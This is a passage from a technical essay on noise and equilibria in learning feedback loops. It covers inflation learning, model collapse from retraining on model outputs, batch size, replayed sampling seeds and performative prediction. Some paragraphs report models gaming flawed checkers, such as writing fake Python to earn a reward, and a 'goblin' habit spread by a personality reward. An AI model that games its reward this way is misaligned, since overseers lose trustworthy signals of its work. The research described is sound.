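Noise is needed only to start the escape. The mean dynamics oppose the escape very close to the equilibrium, but reinforce it a short way along the route. QuantEcon's *Escaping Nash Inflation*, a lecture that recomputes the model, shows why. The government's method keeps a running estimate of how much inflation varies, and unusual inflation rates have a large influence when that estimate is low. After a long spell of inflation near 5%, the estimate is very low. Starting from the belief in step 2, the mean dynamics alone take inflation from 3.1% down to 1.7% before returning it to 5%. If the estimate is up to date at the start, inflation rises straight back to 5%.

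The direction of the escape also depends on this delay. QuantEcon compared four patterns of shocks that could move the government's beliefs away from the equilibrium. With the delay, the fastest escape led to inflation of about 0.1%. When the estimate of variation adjusted instantly, the fastest escape led to about 6.5%, which is worse than the starting point. The noise was the same in both cases, so the escapes lead to low inflation because of how the government learns.

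### How often the escapes happen

The exponential law has surprisingly little to do with the timing of these escapes. The barrier in the simpler model is only about 0.0005. QuantEcon simulated 400 runs from the equilibrium for each step size and recorded when the beliefs had first moved a set distance away:

| Step size | Average periods until the first escape | exp(V/γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 1.005 |
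| 0.05 | 28 | 1.010 |
| 0.02 | 77 | 1.025 |
| 0.01 | 174 | 1.051 |
| 0.005 | 406 | 1.105 |

The average escape time is roughly 1.4/γ to 2/γ, which reflects how long beliefs take to drift away from the equilibrium and follow the escape route. The exponential factor would matter only for step sizes nearer to 0.0005. Williams reports a similar criticism by Kolyuzhnov, Bogomolova and Slobodyan, who argued that in this model the theory captures the rate of escape only for very small steps. Williams replies that the theory's predictions fit simulations of two other models at plausible step sizes. The inflation model therefore provides little evidence of long waiting times, though it does give good evidence that escapes follow a predictable route. All the simulated escapes in QuantEcon's table ended at low inflation.

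Cho and colleagues also analysed a richer version, in which the government takes past inflation and unemployment into account. In 1,000 simulated runs, the escape times were roughly exponentially distributed, and every run stayed close to the predicted route. The richer version escaped sooner than the simpler one at each step size they simulated, because the government could discover that inflation has no lasting effect on unemployment while still believing in a short-lived one. Their calculated barrier for the richer version is less reliable, because Williams later found that it rested on a misapplied theorem. The error doesn't affect the simpler version or the simulations.

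The escapes die out when the steps decrease. A government that gives all past data equal weight takes steps of 1/k, so each new observation moves its beliefs less, and an unusual run of shocks must last longer and longer to start an escape. QuantEcon's lecture on adaptive learning describes such a government as stuck near 5% inflation. Using all past data makes the government's estimates more precise, but the relationship it estimates holds only under its own bad policy.

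### Why the good outcome doesn't last

Once inflation is near zero and the public expects it to stay there, the only variation comes from the random errors. In these data, an unexpected rise in inflation does go with lower unemployment. As the earlier high-inflation data lose influence on the estimate, the fitted slope returns towards −1. The government again sees a benefit in inflation and gradually raises it, and the mean dynamics carry it back towards 5%.

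Noise still helps this government a lot. In a simulation of 20,000 periods with a step size of 0.02, QuantEcon found that the chosen inflation rate averaged 2.5%, half its equilibrium value. The rate was above 4% in only a tenth of the periods and below 2% in a third. But the improvement lasts only because new escapes keep interrupting the return to equilibrium, and escapes are less frequent when the step size is smaller.

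Williams found the same pattern in a model of a monopolist that estimates how strongly its customers react to price. The firm ignores the correlation between shocks to its costs and shocks to demand, so at the equilibrium it thinks customers are twice as sensitive as they are. It charges about 3.3, although 5 would earn it more. Occasionally, a run of unusual shocks makes customers seem less sensitive. The firm raises its price, learns more from the wider range of prices, and its estimate gets close to the true value. Then the usual correlation returns and the price falls back. When Williams made the two kinds of shock independent, escapes of this size never occurred, even in simulations of millions of periods, but the equilibrium price was then already 5 and needed no correction.

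In both models, the learner's error lasts because its own behaviour limits the data it sees, and chance temporarily widens that data. Something similar could happen to the company with the chat model. Suppose a filter wrongly scores frank replies as unhelpful, and the model has nearly stopped giving them. A few unusual batches might produce a version that is frank more often and that users turn out to like. But if the filter stays the same, later rounds will tend to remove the frankness again.

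The company can stop retraining while the model is in its good state, or it can change the drift so that the good state becomes an equilibrium, for instance by correcting the filter or adding frank replies to the anchor data. More noise would only make the model return to the good state more often.

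## How batch size sets the amount of noise

A larger batch makes the loop less noisy without changing its mean dynamics. In the running example, a few hundred independent training texts per round are enough to make escape from 0.885 practically impossible. This assumes the texts are independent, which in practice they often aren't.

### The ratio γ/n

The earlier calculations fixed the mix at exactly 90 replies and 10 anchor texts. Here it is simpler to let n be the number of training texts, each of which the developer draws at random, with a 90% chance of a model reply and a 10% chance of an anchor text. Each text is then undesirable with probability f(x), independently of the others. The number of undesirable texts has variance n f(1−f), so their share has variance f(1−f)/n. Training moves x a fraction γ of the way to that share, and the noise in one round therefore has variance

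γ² f(1−f)/n.

Riis's formula for neutral resampling is the special case f(x) = x.

The drift in one round is γF, which doesn't depend on n. Over 1/γ rounds, or one unit of the time t, the drift adds up to about F and the variance to about

(1/γ) × γ² f(1−f)/n = (γ/n) f(1−f).

The ratio γ/n therefore determines the strength of the noise relative to the drift. A loop with γ = 0.5 and 100 texts per round is as noisy relative to its drift as one with γ = 0.1 and 20 texts per round.

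The same ratio appears in stochastic gradient descent, with the learning rate in place of γ and the number of examples per update (the batch size) in place of n. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) found that training behaves about the same when the learning rate and batch size change by the same factor. *On the different regimes of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) calls the ratio a "temperature" (unrelated to sampling temperature) and reports that it governs training only below a critical batch size.

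The ratio doesn't make learning rate and batch size interchangeable. *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) points out that a lower learning rate reduces both the step and the noise, while a larger batch reduces only the noise. Less noise can also help a learner escape a bad state. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) fitted a formula for when a network escapes a state in which it hasn't learned a recall task. A higher learning rate helped by increasing the step size and hurt by adding noise, and the two effects nearly cancelled. Batch size affected only the noise, so larger batches made higher learning rates usable.

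### Waiting times in the running example

The barrier formula of the previous section divides the drift by the variance of the noise. With the variance above, the barrier out of the equilibrium at 0.885 is proportional to n:

V = n × ∫ 2(f−x) / (f(1−f)) dx, from 0.565 to 0.885.

The integral is about 0.16, so the waiting time grows like exp(0.16n/γ). This number and the ones that follow come from a new calculation for the running example and have no published source.

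The formula treats the noise as normally distributed, which is called the diffusion approximation. Azizian and colleagues define the cost of a path from the full distribution of the noise instead. In one dimension with independent texts, their definition leads to a simple recipe: at each x, find the positive number s that solves

1 − f + f e^(−s) = e^(−sx),

and integrate s over the same range. The table compares the two quantities to be integrated.

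| x | Drift f(x) − x | Diffusion approximation | Exact s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.023 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.048 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.70 | 0.060 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.060 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 0.80 | 0.047 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 0.85 | 0.023 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Both quantities are zero at the two ends of the range. Adding up each column and multiplying by the spacing of 0.05 gives 0.16 for the approximation and about 0.145 for the exact version, so the approximation overstates the barrier by about a tenth.

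At γ = 0.5, the exponential factors are as follows.

| Texts per round, n | exp(0.16n/γ) | exp(0.145n/γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 18 |
| 50 | 9 million | 2 million |
| 100 | 8 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^12 |
| 1,000 | about 10^139 | about 10^126 |

The waiting time in rounds is this factor times a number that changes little with n. A standard refinement of the theory gives a value of roughly 30 for that number when γ = 0.5. With ten texts per round, the loop would stay near 0.885 for roughly 500 rounds, or about 40 years of monthly retraining. With 50 texts per round, it would stay there for millions of years.

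The exponent comes from a theory that assumes small steps, and a step of 0.5 is large, so it needs a second check. Calculating the most likely escape path over separate rounds, instead of treating time as continuous, gives an exponent of about 0.29n at γ = 0.5, which agrees with 0.145n/γ. Along that path, the undesirable share of the batch falls short of its expected value for about ten rounds in a row, by up to 13 percentage points. With 1,000 texts, a shortfall of 12 points is about ten standard deviations, and escape would require several such rounds in a row.

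The diffusion approximation's error looks small here, but because it is in the exponent, it changes the waiting time by a factor of about 10^13 at n = 1,000. Doering, Sargsyan and Sander found the same problem in *Extinction times for birth-death processes*, using a model of an epidemic that persists until chance ends it. In one example with a population of 1,000, the approximation underestimated the expected time to extinction by a factor of about ten million. They showed that the exponent is reliable only if the drift is small along the whole escape route. Because the approximation can err in either direction, the large entries in the table are better read as "never" than as estimates.

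Fixing the anchor share at exactly 10%, as in the earlier calculations, makes escape even harder, because the number of anchor texts then doesn't vary. If n counts only the model's replies, the exact barrier rises from 0.145n to about 0.29n.

Experiments on ordinary training support the exponential dependence on batch size. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020) measured how fast stochastic gradient descent leaves a minimum and found that the logarithm of the escape rate falls linearly as the batch grows. Those minima were shallow enough, and the batches small enough, for escapes to happen during the experiments. But if a company retrains on thousands of independent conversations and its model has settled at a stable equilibrium like the one at 0.885, sampling noise will almost never move the model out of it.

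### Near the boundary

Batch size matters in a less extreme way for a loop that starts close to the boundary between the basins, where the outcome depends on the noise in the first few rounds. That noise shrinks like 1/√n. For γ = 0.5 and a start at 0.60, on the bad side, the straight-line approximation gives these chances of going to 0 first:

| Texts per round, n | Chance of going to 0 |
|---|---|
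| 10 | 34% |
| 50 | 18% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.002% |

A model that starts equally far on the good side has the same chances of moving to 0.885. Reducing the batch size to help a model at 0.60 would therefore harm a model at 0.53 just as much.

The boundary stays at 0.565 for every batch size n, because it solves f(x) = x and f doesn't depend on n. A larger batch only makes the loop follow the mean dynamics more closely, whichever equilibrium they lead to.

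This holds only if the developer scales up the anchor data together with the replies. If the number of anchor texts stays fixed while the number of replies grows, the anchor share falls and the boundary moves down towards 0.5, which enlarges the bad basin. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the number of real texts per round matters and their share doesn't. Gilestro studied a loop that resamples its own output without sharpening it, and measured diversity as the chance that two random samples differ. With m real samples per round and a much larger number n of model outputs, the loop keeps a fraction of about

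2m/(2m+1)

of the diversity in the real data. One real sample per round keeps two thirds, and ten keep 95%, however large n is. The reason is that the pull of the real data is about m/n and the noise is about 1/n, so n cancels out of their ratio.

In the running example, the anchor data also have to counteract the sharpening, which doesn't weaken as n grows. Ten anchor texts among a million replies would preserve nearly all the diversity in a neutral loop, but removing the bad equilibrium requires an anchor share above 17.2%.

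### When a thousand samples are worth ten

So far, n has counted independent texts. Suppose instead that any two texts in a batch have correlation ρ, perhaps because many users wrote about the same event that month. The variance of the undesirable share is then the same as for

n_eff = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent texts, which statisticians call the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.01, a batch of 1,000 is worth about 91 independent texts, and a batch of a million is worth about 100. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

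*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to language models that grade text. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate their shared errors.

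In a retraining loop, correlation that arises afresh each round makes the noise larger than the batch size suggests. With ρ = 0.1, even a million conversations have about the variance of ten independent ones. The waiting times for n = 10 may still not apply, because the effective sample size describes only the variance, and the barrier depends on how likely extreme batches are. If one event can affect every conversation in a month, a single batch may move the loop much further than ten independent texts would, but a weak and bounded shared influence may never move it out of the equilibrium.

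An influence counts as noise only if it is new in each round. A shared error that returns every month is a lasting bias, so it is part of the drift.

### Replaying the same random draws

In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) showed this difference in an experiment that varied only the random numbers used for sampling. In each generation, a small language model continued 4,200 opening phrases from Wikipedia paragraphs. A filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and Liu and Han trained a fresh copy of the original model on them to produce the next generation.

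They used vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. To choose the next token (a word or part of a word), vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token whose probability divided by its random number is largest. A token with an unusually small random number therefore has a good chance of being picked even if its probability is low. A seed is a number that determines these draws. If a developer submits a batch of requests with the same seed, all the requests receive the same random numbers at any given position in their text.

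Each continuation, taken alone, is a correct sample from the model, so no test of a single text would reveal the problem. But across the batch, the random draws favor the same tokens at the same positions in unrelated texts. Before any retraining, 6% to 9% of the texts from five models began with the same three words as another text in the batch. With a separate seed for each request, at most 0.3% did.

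Liu and Han compared four rules for setting the seeds. They measured variety as the fraction of four-word phrases that were distinct across 800 continuations. At the start, this fraction was at least 0.98 under every rule. After three generations, the fractions were as follows.

| Rule | Same draws across the batch? | Same draws in every generation? | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
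| Replayed | yes | yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Fresh | yes | no | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| Fixed per request | no | yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Independent | no | no | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Variety collapsed only when the whole batch shared the same random draws and every generation reused them. In the smaller model, the phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of the 800 texts at the start, then in 16, 577 and finally all 800. Liu and Han found the same contrast in seven models from five families. The fraction of distinct phrases fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 with replayed seeds but stayed at 0.98 or higher with independent seeds.

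### Why the replayed draw pushes steadily

Liu and Han explained the collapse with a model of a single token. Let p be the token's probability at some position and q the random number it draws there, which is exponentially distributed with mean one. Averaged over the other tokens' draws, the token wins in a share of the batch equal to

w = exp(−q(1−p)/p).

Averaged over q as well, w equals p, so a new draw in each generation doesn't change the token's frequency on average. For a particular q, however, the effect can be large. If p = q = 0.05, then w = 0.39, and the token appears nearly eight times as often as its probability implies.

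Suppose training moves p halfway towards the observed share, raising it from 0.05 to 0.22. If later generations reuse the same q, the token wins more often because its probability is now higher, and p rises to 0.53 and then 0.74. With a new q, the next push would be zero on average, so it would not tend to add to this gain. Under replay, the past determines the next draw, so the error no longer has expected value zero given the past. The steady push becomes part of the mean dynamics and creates a new stable equilibrium at p = 1.

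The other three rules fit the same model. If each request has its own fixed seed, the token is lucky in some requests and unlucky in others, and these pushes average out across the batch. If the whole batch shares a new draw in every generation, the push has mean zero but a large variance,

γ² p(1−p)²/(2−p),

where γ is the fraction of the way that training moves p. With 2,100 independent draws, the variance would be γ² p(1−p)/2,100. For a rare token, the shared draw's variance is about a thousand times larger, so the 2,100 texts have an effective sample size of about two.

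Noise of that size can eventually make a phrase common by luck. Liu and Han continued three of the chains with fresh shared seeds for eight generations. In one, no phrase reached 8% of the texts. In another, "British Army Chief General" first appeared in the fourth generation and reached 14.5% by the eighth. In the third, the most common phrase jumped from 7% to 30% in a single generation.

The models also learned the replayed phrases. When Liu and Han sampled from the collapsed StableLM-2-1.6B with independent seeds, the fraction of distinct phrases recovered to 0.82, but the dominant phrase still appeared in 46% of the texts, so correcting the seeds afterwards can't fully undo the damage. In another run, only 30% of the requests shared the replayed seed. After three generations, the leading phrase appeared in 43% of those requests' texts and in none of the others. In similar runs, phrases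 spread to the remaining requests once they appeared in about 15% of the training texts.

Most chains ran only once per rule, on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. But repeated runs of the replayed chains on the same hardware differed by at most 0.017, far less than the gap between 0.15 and 0.95. The evidence for the mechanism is therefore strong, although it doesn't show how common the mistake is. At a sampling temperature of 0.7, replay made no clear difference over six generations.

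Liu and Han found the underlying mistake in a published study of model collapse by Kazdan and colleagues. The study's program sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time with a single seed. When Liu and Han ran the same kind of call with a small stand-in model, it returned 4,096 texts, of which only 64 were distinct. One data set released with the study had 12,531 rows but only 907 distinct texts, and three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han didn't establish how far this affected the study's conclusions.

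Some models degraded even with independent seeds. Granite-3.3-2B's output became word salad and then strings of brackets within three generations, and two Qwen models declined more slowly. Their texts all differed from one another, so the count of distinct phrases stayed high. Something other than shared sampling noise must have caused this decline. Gilestro measured one candidate, the error a network makes when it imitates its training data. Two text generators spread probability onto items absent from their training data, and an image generator concentrated it on the most common ones. Each type of network erred in its own direction, so a larger sample would not have removed the error.

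### One filter, one grader

Filters and graders also produce errors that return in every round. Suppose the company adds a filter that keeps every undesirable reply but wrongly discards 10% of the desirable ones, perhaps because frank answers look unhelpful to it. The expected share of undesirable texts becomes

f(x) = 0.9 x² / (x² + 0.9(1−x)²),

and the boundary moves from 0.565 to 0.534. A model at 0.55 used to be in the good basin and is now in the bad one. With a small batch, it still has a fair chance of reaching 0 by luck, but with a very large one it almost certainly goes to the bad equilibrium. If the filter discarded 10% of all replies at random, f would stay the same and the developer would only have slightly fewer texts.

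*Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in reinforcement learning where a program checks each answer. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. If the checker randomly accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, the learning signal keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 70% of its strength. An error is systematic if it depends on a feature of the answer, such as a keyword, that the model can learn to produce.

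In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic problems, using 256 answers per step and a checker with either random or systematic errors. Random errors slowed the training but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the checker accepted every answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving too early. When it accepted every answer containing "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the models learned to write something like Python code followed by an arbitrary result. More answers per step would only have given a more precise estimate of the checker's bias toward these words.

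The initial error rate didn't predict the damage. In one test, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted wrong answers close to the right one. When they made it accept only those on one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start but led to a worse result, particularly for one of the models. Systematically rejecting right answers did less harm, because the models could usually learn to avoid whatever triggered the rejection.

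Using a perfect checker in one step out of ten largely repaired the stalled training, but preventing the collapse required a perfect checker in every second step. These experiments ran for at most 500 steps on one task, with errors the researchers designed, so the thresholds may not apply elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's replies after the release of GPT-5.1, and that later versions used it even more. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the data sets it checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problems. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of replies but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin". The habit also spread to replies that didn't use the personality, and OpenAI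 found many mentions of goblins in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, which it believes came partly from earlier models' outputs. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

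## How often the model is updated

If texts arrive at a steady rate, a developer who waits longer between updates trains on larger batches. Larger batches reduce the noise only if the step doesn't grow with them. The timing of updates also affects the mean dynamics, because a large step can overshoot an equilibrium and people need time to react to a new model.

### Daily, weekly and monthly retraining

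Suppose R independent texts arrive per day and the company retrains every τ days, so each batch holds n = Rτ texts. As before, the ratio γ/n sets the strength of the noise relative to the drift.

If every update moves the model by the same fraction γ, more frequent updates make the loop noisier, because γ/n = γ/(Rτ) grows as τ shrinks. The table applies the earlier formulas to the running example, with R = 10 and γ = 0.5.

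| Retraining every | Texts per batch | Chance of going to 0 from 0.60 | Average time spent near 0.885 |
|---|---|---|---|
| day | 10 | 34% | about 500 days |
| week | 70 | 14% | hundreds of millions of years |
| 30 days | 300 | 1% | practically forever |

When the amount of learning per day is fixed, γ/n does not depend on how often the model is updated. If the step is 0.01 for each day since the last update, then γ = 0.01τ and γ/n = 0.01τ/(10τ) = 0.001. Thirty daily updates add noise with a total variance of 30 × 0.01² × f(1−f)/10, and one monthly update adds 0.3² × f(1−f)/300. Both equal 0.0003 f(1−f). A model at 0.60 then has roughly a 0.3% chance of going to 0 on any of the three schedules, and a model at 0.885 practically never leaves.

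A company is close to the first case if it trains on each batch until the model fits it, however large the batch is. It is closer to the second if it makes a single pass over the new texts at a fixed learning rate, because doubling the number of texts then doubles the number of gradient steps. The update frequency also cancels out for a company that keeps all its data. Its step γ is n divided by the total amount of data, so γ/n depends only on that total.

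A news story that affects conversations for a month would make the loop noisier than the table shows, because it would push thirty daily updates in the same direction.

### When a large step overshoots

In the running example, f rises with x, so the average update in a round never moves the model past an equilibrium. The basins are therefore the same for every γ up to 1. This no longer holds if the data shift in the opposite direction to the model.

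*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) uses travel-time forecasts as an example. If an app predicts a quick trip, more drivers take the route and the trip gets slower. Suppose the trip usually takes 30 minutes, and each minute the forecast is below 30 adds 1.5 minutes to the actual time, while each minute above 30 subtracts 1.5. This feedback is stronger than any the paper considers. A forecast of 28 minutes produces a trip of 33. If the developer refits fully to the newest data, the next forecast is 33, which produces a trip of 25.5, and a forecast of 25.5 then produces a trip of 36.75. If each update instead moves the forecast only halfway to the latest trip time (γ = 0.5), the forecasts go from 28 to 30.5 to 29.9 and settle at 30.

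By the earlier rule, one round multiplies a small displacement by 1 + γ(s − 1). The slope s is −1.5 here, so the full refit (γ = 1) multiplies the displacement by −1.5 and the half step (γ = 0.5) multiplies it by −0.25. In general, the displacement shrinks if s is below 1 and γ is below 2/(1 − s), which is 0.8 here.

The frequency of updates matters even when the amount of learning per day is fixed. If the app learns 3% per day and updates weekly, each step is 0.21 and the forecasts settle. If it updates monthly instead, each step is 0.9 and the errors grow by a quarter with each update.

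Hardt proved both points for the straight-line model described earlier. Without a penalty on large predictions, full refits converge only if the feedback lies between −1 and 1, while small, decreasing gradient steps converge for any feedback below 1. Above 1, smaller steps only slow the movement away from the equilibrium.

Hardt also showed that three successive models are enough to calculate the equilibrium. The forecasts 28, 33 and 25.5 change by +5 and then −7.5. The ratio of the changes is −1.5, so the equilibrium is 28 + 5/(1 + 1.5) = 30. This calculation requires exact averages. With small batches, noise in the changes could make their ratio useless, especially near the equilibrium, where the changes are small.

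If a loop has several equilibria, overshooting can also change which one it reaches. Suppose the company with the chat model adds an emergency rule to train on anchor data alone in any round where x exceeds 0.9. The equilibria remain 0, 0.565 and 0.885. If the model starts at 0.95, a step of γ = 0.1 takes it to 0.855, where the rule no longer applies, and it returns to 0.885. A step of 0.5 takes it to 0.475, below the boundary at 0.565, and it then goes to 0. Any step above about 0.41 has this effect, even without noise. A rule that overcorrected near the good equilibrium could move the model into the bad basin in the same way.

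### Feedback too weak for a second equilibrium

Noise can move a loop to a different equilibrium only if the loop has more than one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives a condition under which it has only one. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that expects an applicant to default, for example, may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

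In their definition, a model is performatively stable if deploying it produces data on which no other model has a lower expected loss. Retraining on those data returns the same model. The term is slightly misleading here because it covers every equilibrium, including those that repeated retraining moves away from. In the running example, 0, 0.565 and 0.885 are all performatively stable.

Their condition involves three quantities:

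- The sensitivity is how far the distribution of the data can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters.
- The smoothness constant limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.
- The curvature is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters change. It must be positive.

Let the feedback strength be

sensitivity × smoothness constant / curvature.

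Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the feedback strength is below 1, full retraining converges to a single performatively stable model from any starting model. Deploying any two models and refitting each to the data it produces multiplies the distance between them by at most the feedback strength. With a strength of 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance by a factor of at least 1,024. There can't be two different equilibria, because retraining would leave the distance between them unchanged.

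In the running example with squared error as the loss, the feedback strength is the steepest slope of f, which is 1.8 at x = 0.5. To bring it below 1, the developer would need an anchor share above 50%. But a share above 17.2% already removes the bad equilibrium, so the condition is much stricter than necessary here.

With finite batches, a retraining loop that meets a somewhat stricter condition stays close to its single equilibrium with high probability. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues requires the batch size to grow with the logarithm of the round number, because more rounds give more chances for an extreme batch. If that equilibrium is undesirable, noise can provide at most a temporary escape, as in the inflation model.

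The requirement of positive curvature is a serious limitation. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is linear in a parameter θ that ranges from −1 to 1. When θ is positive, full retraining on the resulting data sets it to −1, and when θ is negative, full retraining sets it to 1. The model therefore alternates between the two values forever, however weak the feedback is. The training losses of neural networks aren't convex in their parameters, so the theorem doesn't cover language models.

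### Deploying after every update or after many

Updating a model affects the data only once the updated model is deployed. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared two deployment schedules. Under greedy deployment, the developer releases the model after each update on a single example. Under lazy deployment, the developer makes many such updates on data collected while one model is deployed before releasing the next.

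Greedy and lazy deployment both provably converge if the feedback strength is below 1. Under greedy deployment, the error shrinks like 1/k, where k is the number of deployments. Under lazy deployment, it can shrink like 1/k^α for any positive α, provided the developer collects about k^(1.1α) examples between deployments k and k+1. Ignoring constants, reducing the error to a hundredth takes 100 deployments and 100 examples under greedy deployment, compared with 10 deployments and nearly 600 examples under lazy deployment with α = 2.

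In their experiments, greedy deployment generally did better when the feedback was weak, and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. Lazy deployment averages out more noise before people react to the new model. But as the interval between deployments grows, lazy deployment gets closer to a full refit, so with feedback like that in the travel-time example, it would overshoot where small greedy steps would settle.

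Li and Wai (2024) removed the requirement of convexity in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*. They looked for models where the average gradient of the loss is close to zero on the data the model itself produces. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) calls such solutions "good enough". For greedy deployment, Li and Wai could guarantee only an approximate solution, with an error proportional to the sensitivity and to the variance of the gradient noise. For lazy deployment, this error vanishes as the interval between deployments grows.

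Noise therefore worsens the guarantee for greedy deployment. But the guarantee doesn't distinguish between equilibria, because the average gradient is zero at all three equilibria of the running example, even the one at 0.565. A longer interval may bring a model closer to an equilibrium, but not necessarily to a better one.

### When people take time to react

So far, we have assumed that the data depend only on the currently deployed model. In practice, some people still act on what they learned about earlier versions. Brown, Hod and colleagues (2022) account for this in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* by letting the new data depend on both the current model and the previous data.

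In one of their examples, the data move a fraction r of the way in each round towards what the current model would eventually produce. If the developer refits fully every time, the average share in the new model is

x(k+1) = (1 − r) x(k) + r f(x(k)).

This is the noise-free equation for the retraining loop, with r in place of γ. A slow population therefore affects the mean dynamics in the same way as a small step. With r = 0.5, the travel-time forecasts would settle even under full refits. Slow reactions also dampen noise, because only part of the population responds to an unusual model before the next one replaces it.

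Memory can also make the feedback stronger. In another example from Brown and colleagues, the new outcome is 1 + 0.6 × the old outcome + 0.6 × the prediction. Without the term for the old outcome, each change in the model would be 0.6 times as large as the one before, and retraining would converge. With that term, each change is 1.2 times as large as the last. Waiting for people to finish reacting doesn't help, because the outcome then settles at 2.5 + 1.5 × the prediction, and each change is 1.5 times as large as the last. Retraining would converge in this example only if the coefficient shared by the two terms were below 0.5.

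Brown and colleagues proved that retraining every round converges when the reactions are weak enough. Their bound on the number of rounds is lower for this strategy than for waiting until the data settles before each retraining. In a population with several groups that learn about new models at different speeds, the two strategies take a similar number of rounds, but a developer who waits trains far fewer models.

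People may also anticipate the next update. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) uses spam filters as an example. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers write emails that get past it. The developer moves first, and a good developer chooses a filter that still works after the spammers have adapted. If the developer instead retrains every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the current filter hardly matters to the spammers. They now move first, and they do best by choosing emails that will get past the filter the developer trains in response.

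Zrnic and colleagues proved that the slower side becomes the leader if the difference in speed is large enough. The faster side has time to find its best reply between the slower side's moves, so the slower side learns to choose with that reply in mind. The equilibrium generally depends on which side leads. Changing how often the model is updated can therefore move the equilibrium itself, whereas noise only moves the model relative to it.

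Faster updates can benefit both the developer and its opponents. For logistic regression, a standard classification method, Zrnic and colleagues found a setting in which both sides prefer the equilibrium where the developer follows. This assumes that people want a high score and can change their features but not their true class. The result may matter little for a chat model whose users rate replies without thinking about the next version. It applies better to people with a stake in the outcome, such as marketers who write web pages for the model to learn from.

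### Starting points with several equilibria

When the feedback is strong enough to allow several equilibria, an early model's effects on the population can last after the model has changed. Dong and Ratliff, in *Which Echo Chamber?*, simulated a company that hires from two groups of equally productive applicants. If one group makes up less than 30% of those hired, fewer of its members apply in the next round; above 30%, more of them apply, until they are half of all applicants.

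The group started at 30% of the applicants, and the company retrained its hiring model 300 times, each time on 100 new applicants. When the first model favoured the group, the group was still well represented among the applicants at the end. When the first model disadvantaged it, its share dwindled. In both cases the final model ignored group membership, so the outcomes differed only in who applied. A share of zero would be an absorbing state, because nobody from the group would then apply. Dong and Ratliff show one run from each starting model, which isn't enough to estimate how often sampling noise would reverse the result.

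They also derived conditions that guarantee that a starting point leads to the neighbourhood of a particular equilibrium. Their method treats retraining as a differential equation, so the guarantee applies to loops with small updates. A company that makes rare, large updates could jump out of the region where these conditions hold, as in the example with the emergency rule.

### Mixtures of models under strong feedback

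If the condition of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't hold, a performatively stable model may not exist. They give an example in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 if it is lower. Fully refitting the model to the latest data each time makes its forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Even when a stable model exists, finding it can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

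Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both problems by letting the developer pick a model at random for each prediction. They call such a mixture of models stable if no single model would have a lower expected loss on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that a developer can get a stable mixture by giving equal weight to every model deployed by any no-regret training method. A method has no regret if its average loss over time ends up no higher than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The result requires no assumption about the strength or continuity of the feedback.

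Sampling noise has little effect in the proof. In each round, the difference between the loss on the sampled data and its expected value has mean zero given the past, so these differences average out over many rounds. The remaining gap is the regret per round.

Refitting to the whole history instead of the latest batch is a no-regret method if the loss has positive curvature. In the example with no stable model, refitting this way from a start at 1/2 or above gives the forecasts 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, which approach 1/2. The old data dampen the oscillation by making each step smaller. Farina and Perdomo also proved their result for greedy gradient descent, but left open whether it holds for lazy deployment.

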